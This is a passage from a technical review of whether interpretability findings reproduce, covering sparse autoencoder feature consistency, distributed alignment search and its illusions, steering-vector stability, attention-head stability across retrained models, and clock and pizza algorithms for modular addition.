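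Their measure pairs the features of two dictionaries one to one and averages the absolute cosine over all pairs. TopK SAEs reached 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B. These figures are average similarities, not the share of features that reappeared. Chance would give roughly 0.15 rather than zero because the pairing picks the best available partners. Both figures come from the most consistent setting in each sweep, which for Pythia was k = 20, the smallest value tried.

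The measure tracks similarity in meaning. When a language model rated the similarity of paired features' explanations from 1 to 10, pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3 and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Common features were much more consistent than rare ones, with average cosines of 0.96 for the most frequent and 0.51 for the rarest.

Song and colleagues attribute the high scores to the TopK design, since SAEs with an L1 penalty scored only 0.47 on Pythia-160M. This is the reverse of what Paulo and Belrose found, and Gerasimov and colleagues also report more stable features with an L1 penalty. Their figures for GPT-2 are:

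| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

Dead features may explain much of the contradiction. A feature that never fires gets little or no training, so its direction stays close to its random starting point and lowers the average cosine. The L1 dictionaries of Song and colleagues contained many dead or nearly dead features, while Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term to revive dead features. If this explanation is right, neither design is inherently more consistent, and a comparison needs to report how many features are in use.

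The table also suggests a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, since the most stable SAE reconstructs the activations worst. But the trade-off isn't strict. JumpReLU explains as much variance as TopK with k = 80 and has a third as many unstable features, although it uses 13 more features per token.

Song and colleagues use a theorem about sparse dictionaries to argue that consistency is achievable in principle. The theorem applies if every activation is exactly a sum of at most k features, no two such sums coincide, and the data are varied enough. Any two dictionaries that reproduce the data perfectly must then be identical except for the order and scale of their features.

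Real SAEs are far from these conditions. They leave some variance unexplained, and the set of examples in the theorem has

k · C(F, k)²

members, where C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from F. For k = 20 and F = 16,384, that is about 10¹³³. Fewer examples may be enough, but the theorem doesn't promise it. It also requires any 2k features to be linearly independent. Three features in one plane never are, so as soon as k is 2 or more, the theorem excludes the situation that Gerasimov and colleagues blame for instability.

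Synthetic data also show that two dictionaries can disagree without either being wrong. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on data made from 80 true features, the learned features matched the true ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. An SAE with spare capacity can learn several good versions of the same feature, and another run may learn different ones.

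Another approach is to restrict where features can lie. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, worked with image models, where TopK SAEs had an average cosine of about 0.5 between runs on the model DINOv2. In one example, the second most important feature for recognising a rabbit had no close counterpart in another run. Their method makes each decoder direction a weighted average of real activations:

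D = WA

Each row of A is an activation from the data, and each row of W contains nonnegative weights that sum to 1, so directions can no longer point into regions without data. Fel and colleagues report that a relaxed version, which allows small departures from this rule, reconstructs as well as ordinary SAEs and is much more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction with the approach on text activations, so its benefits may not carry over to language models.

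They had more success pooling features from several runs. They removed near-duplicates and estimated how often each remaining feature reappeared. They used the 16,384 most reproducible features as the starting point for a new SAE and trained it briefly on about two million tokens. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. It did slightly better than the ordinary SAE on two of four standard benchmarks and slightly worse on the other two. A dictionary built from the least reproducible features reconstructed activations much worse.

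During the brief training, some of the selected features drifted towards directions that reappear less often. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions help reconstruction and are not just noise. Pooling also requires training several SAEs, although Lim and colleagues could predict quite well from a single run which features would reappear. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time.

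Features can match between runs because the runs share a setting, such as the random seed. The developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it started from the same seed. Features that match across its layers may therefore match partly because they began as the same random vectors. Pooling avoids this problem by selecting features that reappear from different starting points, but the pooled runs still share a dictionary size, a value of k and an order of training data. To test whether the pooled dictionary is reproducible, researchers could build two pools from separate sets of runs, each with its own data order, and count how many features the final dictionaries share.

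## Are subspaces found by intervention a firmer basis?

Retrained sparse autoencoders may describe the same plane of activation space with different features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the plane itself and tests each candidate by changing the model's activations. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

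### Swapping rotated coordinates

DAS starts from a hypothesis about what the model computes. For IOI, an analyst might suppose that the model records whether the repeated name first stood in first or second place, and then answers with the name in the other place. The search has five steps:

1. Choose the variable (here, the place of the repeated name), a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k.
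2. Take a base prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", and a source prompt where the variable has the other value, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave the drink to".
3. Rotate both activation vectors with the same matrix R, replace k of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, and rotate back.
4. Continue the base run. If those coordinates hold the variable, the model should now treat the second name as the repeated one and answer "John".
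5. Repeat over many pairs, adjusting R by gradient descent so that the outputs match the predictions. The model's own weights stay frozen.

If the columns of P are the k chosen directions, the swap is

patched state = h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base)

PPᵀ depends only on the subspace, so two runs that find one plane with different axes make exactly the same swap. The objective adds up the cross-entropy over all pairs:

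loss(R) = Σ CE(answer the algorithm predicts, network's output after the swap)

The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer.

Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation matters with a network of two hidden neurons that computes "p and q":

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, where a positive output means "true"

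With p = 0 and q = 1, the output is −1.2, or "false". Replacing p with its value from a source where both inputs are 1 should change the output to "true". If we assume that h₁ holds p and copy it from the source, the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false". The copy fails because the two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20°. Rotating back separates p and q, and copying only the p coordinate gives an output of 0.08, which is "true".

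In a larger test, Geiger and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects are either both equal or both unequal, (w = x) = (y = z). DAS found subspaces for the two equalities with 100% accuracy, while a search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%. The method can also reject a hypothesis, since accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected by guessing when they looked for a subspace that held the identity of the first object.

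Even a perfect score does not settle what a subspace represents. In a language model tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another, DAS found a subspace that seemed to encode whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second search split this subspace into two parts that encoded the identities of the two words, with up to 98% accuracy, so the model had stored the words there rather than the relation between them. All these accuracies were measured on the pairs used to train the rotation.

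### Why an average is steadier than its parts

*CircuitSteer* offers figures on how well a direction survives resampling, although its directions come from averaging SAE features and not from a search by intervention. The method finds features that distinguish prompts with some behaviour from prompts without it. At each layer, it averages their decoder directions into a steering vector, which an analyst adds to the residual stream to change the behaviour. These are the results for two resamples of the prompts in Gemma-2-2B, where sycophancy means agreeing with the user's stated opinion:

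| | Toxic text | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Feature overlap | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Averaging produces the gap between the first and last rows. Suppose two circuits each have eight features at one layer and share six of them, a Jaccard overlap of 0.6. If all the features are perpendicular, the averages of the two sets have a cosine of 6/8 = 0.75. If every pair of different features has a cosine of 0.3, the averages have a cosine of 0.94, because what the features have in common adds up while their differences partly cancel.

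With the same pairwise cosine of 0.3, two circuits that shared no features would produce vectors with a cosine of 0.77. A high cosine should therefore be compared with a baseline, and another experiment in *CircuitSteer* provides a rough one. When the comparison prompts for sycophancy came from unrelated web text or Wikipedia, the resulting circuits shared no edges with the original circuit, and their vectors had no effect on the behaviour. These vectors still had a cosine of 0.33 to 0.35 with the original vectors.

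Other results from the same experiment make the agreement look less secure. Redrawing only the comparison prompts, from the same domain, gave a cosine of 0.94 for toxicity but 0.45 for sycophancy. For sycophancy, the reduction in the behaviour also fell from 0.070 to 0.014. Two resamples, apparently the same two as in the table, had an average cosine with vectors from the original data split of only 0.83 for toxicity and 0.77 for sycophancy. Two resamples are too few to show which of these figures is typical. All the results also use one fixed set of autoencoders, so they don't show whether the vectors would survive retraining the autoencoders.

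Similar behaviour is even weaker evidence. In Gemma-2-2B, the full method reduced toxicity by 0.075, and a version with a random projection in place of the trained autoencoder reduced it by 0.062. The random version failed on the other three combinations of model and task tested, but a modest drop in toxicity doesn't require one particular direction.

### One direction in many languages

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) tests learned directions on inputs very unlike their training data. It uses DAS to find a single direction for a grammatical construction in one language, then swaps activations along that direction in other languages.

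One construction was number agreement. The English pairs contrast "The man near the cabinet", which should continue with "is", and "The men near the cabinet", which should continue with "are". The Italian pairs use "L'uomo" and "Gli uomini" with "è" and "sono". A direction is successful if swapping only the coordinate along it makes the model switch verbs. The other constructions were the choice between "he" and "she" after a name, and sentences like "I know what she saw", where "what" replaces an object after the verb. Boguraev and colleagues tested the three constructions in twelve, thirteen and seven languages respectively, using four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They trained a direction at every layer and at three positions in the sentence, and scored each on 100 new pairs by how far the source's word gained on the base's word.

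Transfer to other languages was significantly stronger than in the two main controls for every model, construction and position. One control kept the sentences but replaced the answer words with unrelated ones, such as "dog" and "give". The other applied each direction to a different construction.

To check whether the results depended on vocabulary, Boguraev and colleagues also tested new answer words that follow the same grammar, such as "has" and "have" for "is" and "are". Transfer for number agreement was still higher than both controls in every case. For the "what she saw" sentences, it was higher than the unrelated-word control in only 4 of 12 comparisons. They attribute this weaker result partly to the small number of languages and partly to very high scores within each language, which make the normalised transfer scores look small.

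Boguraev and colleagues estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in the grammatical distance between two languages lowered the transfer score by 0.32 to 1.04, depending on the construction and position. Language family predicted transfer less well, since transfer within a family was significantly stronger than transfer in general in only 13 of 36 comparisons. A direction that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

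This is good evidence that a direction learned in one language can control the same construction in another. It doesn't yet show that separate searches find the same direction, because Boguraev and colleagues trained only one direction per language at each site. They published the directions, so other researchers could compare the English and Italian ones directly.

### Effects that the patch creates

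Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that swapping a subspace can change the output as predicted even if the model doesn't use that subspace. The patch can combine a disconnected direction, which differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers, with a dormant direction, which could affect the output but doesn't differ between the prompts:

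v = (disconnected + dormant) / √2

The difference along the disconnected part determines how far the patch moves the state along v. Because v also has a dormant part, the patch moves the state along that part too, which changes the output.

Their toy network has a state with three coordinates. Raising the input by 1 raises the first and third coordinates by 1 and leaves the second alone. The output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The first coordinate is therefore disconnected, the second is dormant, and the network really uses the third. Here is what each patch does when the source input is 1 higher than the base input:

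| What the patch copies | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Whole state | 1 |
| Third coordinate | 1 |
| First coordinate | 0 |
| Second coordinate | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 1 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | −1 |
| Direction (0.44, 0.55, 0.71) | 2.08 |

The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes the output test as well as the third coordinate does, although the two are perpendicular. An analyst who measured only changes in output could not tell which one the network uses.

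The same thing can happen in IOI. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small that seemed to encode the position of the names, although Wang and colleagues had found almost no role for that layer. Swapping activations along this direction alone lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while swapping all of the layer's activations raised it by 8%. MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each layer maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output.

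Makelov and colleagues do not reject DAS. They also found a direction for name position in the residual stream and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes the word "illusion" and treats well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". The toy network gives this view some support, because one can describe it as having two signals, along (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that the descriptions are equivalent, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair of signals.

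Much of the dispute depends on which claim someone is making. The patch is direct evidence that changing this direction controls the output, but it is not enough to show that the model uses the direction on ordinary prompts.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) measured how often learned directions have effects beyond what the network itself produces. They compared each direction's effect with that of whole-state patching, which copies the entire state at the same site and involves no training. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of the state add up to the effect of the whole, so one part's effect can exceed the whole effect only if the other parts push the output the opposite way.

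In six small models, DAS with the usual cross-entropy loss had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole state, either alone or together with another part of the sentence, had no significant positive effect. Most of those changes were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the whole prompt.

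Intervening on a learned direction can have a much larger effect than copying the network's whole state at the same site. In a movie review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of replacing the prompt, while a learned direction there produced 86%. Holding the attention patterns fixed reduced the learned direction's effect to 9%, so the direction worked mainly by changing how much later layers attended to the verb.

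When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of whole-state patching, most of the excess disappeared and the result stayed close to that target. However, an effect above the whole-state value doesn't prove that a direction is spurious. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual vector.

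### How flexible can the map be?

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the general version of DAS, in which a learned, invertible map, not necessarily a rotation, separates a state into parts for the variables and a remainder. Tanyel and Ayvaz summarise a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues as showing that this kind of test becomes vacuous if the map is unrestricted.

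XOR helps explain why. Suppose the proposed algorithm stores "at least one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1", and answers "yes" if the first is true and the second is false. Swapping only the first variable can produce a combination that no input has, with "both" true and "at least one" false, for which the algorithm predicts "no". An unrestricted map can assign this and every other combination to a spare state from which the network already gives the predicted answer. The agreement then comes from a lookup table inside the map, so it is little evidence of how the network gets its answers.

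Geiger and colleagues use rotations, which rule out such lookup tables but do not fully remove the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz found excess effects with a single direction. They also cite Sutter and colleagues, who observed that a linear map's interchange accuracy can exceed the network's own task accuracy, perhaps because the map has learned part of the task.

Running DAS on untrained networks checks whether the search can produce effects without learned structure. Geiger and colleagues ran it on random networks that performed at chance on the equality task. The search could not improve interchange accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. They conclude that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. In very wide layers, though, there are many accidental effects that even a rotation can isolate. CausalGym,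 a benchmark whose training procedure Boguraev and colleagues follow, also reports that DAS produces effects in newly initialised language models. The unrelated-word control doesn't test for this, so running the same searches on untrained models would strengthen the multilingual study.

### What to settle before searching

Joshi and colleagues recommend stating the quantity to be measured, the permitted interventions and the explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart. For a learned subspace, that means fixing several choices before looking at the test results:

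- **The dimension.** In a 16-neuron layer, Geiger and colleagues' accuracy for the two equalities rose from 88% with one dimension per variable to 100% with eight, at which point the variables filled the whole layer. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents Boundless DAS, which learns the size during training, and analysts who use it should fix the rule for choosing the size.
- **The map and the objective.** A subspace of k dimensions in a d-dimensional state has k(d − k) adjustable numbers, even with a linear map. That is 2,047 for one direction in a 2,048-dimensional state, and 131,072 for 256 dimensions out of 768.
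- **The test inputs.** They should include new words and sentence templates, because a direction can fit accidents of the training pairs.
- **The controls.** The same search should run on a network with random weights, and whole-state patching at the same site should provide a reference for the size of the effect.

The analyst should also repeat the search and compare the subspaces with each other and with one fitted to another task. The studies here do this only in part. Geiger and colleagues report only the best of three seeds, so readers can't see the spread. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained from three starting points at the last state before the output and compared the results with the direction their theory predicts. The median cosine was 0.89 to 0.98, depending on the model. If the runs deviate independently from the predicted direction, the cosine between two runs would be about 0.79 to 0.96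 (the square of those figures).

The runs would agree substantially, but partly because they share an objective that rewards the largest effect. In the toy network, this objective scores the direction (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), which has an effect of 2.08, above the third coordinate, which the network uses. An objective that targets the correct effect of 1 avoids this exaggeration, but many directions satisfy it, including two that are perpendicular to each other. Different seeds could then find different subspaces that score equally well.

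## What stays the same when the model itself is retrained?

A GPT-2 small retrained from a new seed also has a head 9.9, but the number only indicates where the software stores that head's weights.

### Why two models need matching

Swapping all the weights of heads 9.9 and 9.3 in a trained GPT-2 small leaves every prediction unchanged, because the layer sums its heads' outputs and order doesn't affect a sum. But an analyst who extracts the IOI circuit will now find the name mover at 9.3 instead of 9.9. Each layer's twelve heads can be ordered in 12! ways, about 479 million, so the twelve layers allow roughly 10¹⁰⁴ differently numbered versions of the same model. The neurons in an MLP block can be reordered in the same way. Two identical mechanisms may therefore share no component numbers, which makes the Jaccard overlap between two numbered lists useless for comparing separately trained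 models.

Comparing a model with its retrained version requires a rule for which parts correspond. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five candidates: what a part does, how deep in the network it is, when it appears during training, which other parts it works with, and which region of weight or activation space it occupies. Two attention heads can match on one of these and differ on another, so "the same circuit" is undefined until the analyst states which rule applies.

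### Matching heads by what they attend to

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, matched heads by their attention patterns. For a prompt of n tokens, a head's pattern is an n-by-n table of how much each position attends to itself and to each earlier one. The rows and columns are tokens, which are the same for every model, so there are no internal axes to align. For head i in a reference model, they compute

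similarity(i, j) = average over prompts of the cosine between the tables of heads i and j

stability(i) = average over the other models of the highest similarity(i, j) in the same layer

Suppose a head has similarities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5 with the heads of one retrained model, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 with the heads of another. Its best matches in the two models score 0.9 and 0.7, so its stability is their average, 0.8.

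Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 models across 26 architectures and compared them on 100 prompts. Twenty-four of the architectures were small transformers with 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP blocks, and with one of two optimisers. Each was trained from 50 seeds. The other two were GPT-2 small with each optimiser, trained from five seeds each.

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again. The least stable layer in the 8- and 12-layer models was generally near the middle, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Allowing a head to match heads in any layer of the other model raised the scores slightly but didn't change the trend. The best match was still usually at the same depth, though middle-layer heads often matched heads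 in neighbouring layers.

A stability of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of heads reappear, and unrelated heads would not score zero. No entry in an attention table is negative, every row adds up to 1, and the first token can attend only to itself. Take one head that spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens and another that always attends to the previous token. Their cosine is

√((1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / n)

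which is 0.68 for a prompt of 5 tokens and 0.30 for one of 50. Two heads that each leave 75% of their attention on the first token, and send the rest to different places, have a cosine of about 0.9. Picking the best of eight candidates raises the score further.

Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply when they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, and they attribute the drop to more varied interactions between tokens. But the cosine between the two unrelated heads above also falls by more than half over that range, so part of the drop may come from the measure itself.

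The dip in the middle layers may also partly reflect how much the heads within each model resemble one another. Bali and colleagues found that heads within a single model are least alike in the middle layers. If all eight heads in a layer look alike, each will have a close match in any retrained copy, whether or not the copy has a head with the same role. Subtracting each head's average similarity to all the heads in the same layer of the retrained copy would show how much of the dip remains.

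### Optimisers and important heads

Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all ten 8- and 12-layer architectures, ranging from −0.03 to −0.84. For 2-layer models it was always 1 or −1 because there were only two points. Bali and colleagues therefore tried AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that also shrinks the weights a little at each training step. Stability clearly improved in the deeper models with MLP blocks and in all the models without them, while prediction quality hardly changed.

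The paper concludes that a routine training choice can make heads more reproducible. That would be useful, but the heads may match better only because their attention is more uniform. Smaller query weights tend to produce smaller attention scores, which spread attention more evenly. Two heads that both attend to everything have similar tables, whatever they do with the information. Comparing the gain in best-match similarity with the gain in similarity between randomly paired heads would separate the two explanations.

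Bali and colleagues also set each head's output to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In deeper layers, zeroing the less stable heads tended to hurt prediction more than zeroing the other heads in the same layer. If this is right, the heads an analyst would most want in a circuit are among the hardest to find again in a retrained model. The evidence is thin because the correlations within layers were small and noisy. With eight heads in a layer, a single layer's correlation has to reach about 0.7 in absolute value to be statistically significant.

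### Is the residual stream more stable than the heads?

For both optimisers, the residual stream scored higher than the heads that feed into it. Bali and colleagues suggest that the training objective and the shared stream lead different networks towards similar overall representations, even where their heads differ.

But they scored the heads by the cosine between attention tables and the stream by CKA, which compares how a whole layer arranges the same inputs. A CKA of 0.9 and a best-match cosine of 0.7 are not two readings on one scale. Their chance levels differ too. The small models have 512 dimensions, and the usual approximation for CKA on pure noise gives 0.84 with one activation for each of 100 prompts, but only about 0.1 with all of some 4,500 tokens. (Bali and colleagues used a nonlinear version of CKA, so these values are only a guide.)

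An attention table records which positions a head attends to, but not what it copies from them. The residual stream includes the embedding of the current token, so part of its similarity may come from the input alone. It is also a sum over many components, so it can stay the same while those components change, as the steering vectors in *CircuitSteer* did.

The result supports the more limited claim that retrained networks can arrange the same prompts in similar ways even when their heads have different attention patterns. It does not establish that the residual stream is more stable by any particular amount. A fairer test would apply CKA to both the residual stream and each head's output, and rescale both sets of scores against shuffled prompts.

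### One algorithm, changing heads

An earlier study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), had more encouraging results when comparing what heads do instead of pairing them one to one. It followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training on 300 billion tokens, using EAP-IG to extract circuits for four tasks.

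In Pythia-160M, individual attention heads changed function during training, while the model's performance stayed steady throughout. Head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence such as "Thursday, Friday". It lost that role late in training, just as head 11.0 was gaining it.

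To find out whether the IOI algorithm also changed, Tigges and colleagues worked out the circuit at the end of training. It has the same three steps as in GPT-2 small: detecting the repeated name, passing the signal on through S-inhibition heads, and copying the other name. Copy-suppression heads also take part in the last step, by lowering the score of the wrong name. At each checkpoint the researchers looked for heads that filled these roles and measured

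importance of a step = effect of ablating the heads in that role / effect of ablating every component that could act at that step

The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed stable once the circuit had formed and were also high in the larger models. The same three steps therefore continued to account for much of the behaviour while the heads changed. But researchers can use the test only to detect an algorithm they already have in mind, and at a ratio of 50%, other routes could also contribute.

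The circuit in Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads, though the circuits in the larger models do. Heads with the same function can also have opposite effects on the same task in two models. Copy-suppression heads help with IOI in Pythia but lower the score of the correct name in GPT-2 small.

These comparisons are also a weaker test than retraining from a new seed. Each checkpoint continues from the one before, so head 4.6 keeps its number and much of what it has already learned. The models of different sizes are separate networks, but they were trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

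Trott tested new seeds directly, but on a much simpler function. For nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, he measured how strongly the best head attended to the immediately preceding token. In all 36 models, this attention emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve explained 95% of the variation over training. The head's depth varied considerably more across seeds than the timing did. Attention to the previous token helps predict almost any text, though, so rarer types of head, such as name movers, may not emerge at such consistent times.

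### The same comparison in three model families

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) compared six models from different developers in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a paper from a student research workshop. Each model correctly answers at least 98% of prompts of the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". The researchers patched each head's output at the last token from a prompt where the answer is yes into one where it is no. An effect of 1 would fully restore the "yes" answer.

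| Model | Strongest head | Its depth | Its effect | Next two effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.1 | 61% | 0.32 | 0.28, 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 24.5 | 67% | 0.37 | 0.20, 0.07 |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.5 | 61% | 0.33 | 0.17, 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.15 | 64% | 0.22 | 0.13, 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.4 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.09, 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.8 | 60% | 0.08 | 0.07, 0.07 |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a circuit in which one or two attention heads about two thirds of the way through the model write a "greater than" signal. In the two smallest models, one earlier head feeds both. They report that Llama and Gemma compute the comparison earlier and spread it over many components.

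The patching results support this for Gemma, where no head stands out, but not for Llama, whose strongest head has 2.6 times the effect of the next one. The ratio is 1.7 in Qwen2.5 7B, the largest Qwen, so Llama looks more localised by this measure.

The case that Llama differs therefore rests on a plot of the residual stream along its two directions of greatest variation. In the Qwen models, "yes" and "no" prompts overlap in this plot before the layer with the strongest head and separate after it. In Llama they have already separated by layer 13, two layers before head 15.4. Bhardia and colleagues infer that this head amplifies an existing signal instead of creating it. But such a plot can miss a signal along a direction with less variation, so Qwen might also compute the comparison earlier. Training a classifier on the earlier Qwen layers would test this.

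The evidence for one shared Qwen circuit is also weaker in the two larger Qwen models. The strongest connections Bhardia and colleagues found between heads had effects of 0.40 and 0.15 in the two smallest models, but only 0.06 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.02 in Qwen3 4B. The two models from other families are larger than all four Qwen models, so family and size vary together.

Patching the first digit of either number changed the answer in all six models, so the three families agree at that level. They seem to differ in which components carry the comparison, but Bhardia and colleagues acknowledge that their tools may have failed to isolate a circuit in Llama and Gemma. Not finding the Qwen circuit in those models is weaker evidence of a difference than finding another circuit would be.

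### Two ways to add on a clock face

Researchers can study small networks trained on arithmetic more closely because they can write down the whole calculation. The task here is modular addition, in which the network receives a and b and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. With p = 12, this is clock arithmetic, where 10 + 3 = 1.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers with p = 59. Many of them learned to place the numbers on circles:

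position of a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

The frequency k is a whole number that determines the order of the numbers around the circle. When k = 1, the numbers are in their usual order, and with other values, adding 1 moves further around the circle.

In the "clock" algorithm, which Neel Nanda and others had described earlier, the network adds the two angles. This takes multiplication, as in

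cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

and attention can supply it, because a head multiplies values by attention weights. The network then gives each possible answer c the score

clock score = cos w(a + b − c)

which is highest when c is the right answer.

The "pizza" algorithm averages the two positions instead. On a 12-hour clock face with 12 at 0°, the numbers 10 and 3 add up to 1 and are at 300° and 90°. Their midpoint is at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1, and their midpoint is at 195°, close to the rim. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on the same line through the centre. Pairs that add up to 2 lie on another line, so the network only has to identify which line, or slice of pizza, the midpoint is on.

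Doubling the midpoint's angle does this, because 15° and 195° both become 30°, the position of 1. Absolute values can double an angle approximately:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

A ReLU layer can compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so this algorithm works without learned attention. Its score has an extra factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre:

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

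The factor is zero when a and b are opposite each other. On the 12-hour face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. When p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the midpoint of the most nearly opposite pairs is only 0.027 of a radius from the centre. Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, so that a pair that is opposite on one circle is not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

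Two tests distinguish the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between the gradients of an output score with respect to a's embedding and b's. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two gradients should be the same. Distance irrelevance is low if the correct answer's score depends strongly on a − b, and the pizza formula predicts that it does.

| | Constant attention | Learned attention |
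|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores on single circles, and the clock formula explained about 75%. When Zhong and colleagues gradually strengthened the learned attention, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Some networks may use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest.

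Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task passed Zhong and colleagues' strict test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nonetheless calls the circle a robust regularity and cites seven studies that found it. The two accounts are compatible if those studies mostly used small networks and training settings that favour circles.

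### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are two implementations of one algorithm. They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network of points, which remains the same algorithm whichever data structure a programmer uses.

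The starting point is the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the number must be 10. Each of these evenly spaced sets is called a coset, and the answer is the number the cosets share.

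A prime such as 59 has no useful cosets, but a neuron can respond to something similar. Take a neuron that follows a wave of frequency 17. Because 17 × 7 = 119, which is one more than twice 59, a step of 7 moves the wave by only 1/59 of a cycle. The neuron therefore responds almost equally to 0, 7, 14, 52 and 45, and more weakly to numbers further along this chain. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency gives a soft clue about the answer, and the network adds the clues together:

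score of c = Σ cos(2πf(a + b − c)/p), summed over the learned frequencies f

Zhong and colleagues found the frequencies 17, 3 and 44 in one of their networks. With these frequencies, the right answer scores 3. An answer that is 7 too high still scores 0.99 on frequency 17, but −0.62 on 3 and 0.19 on 44, for a total of 0.56.

McCracken and colleagues also prove how many frequencies are enough. If a network draws m frequencies at random, the right answer beats every other by at least δm with a probability of at least ρ, provided that

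m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

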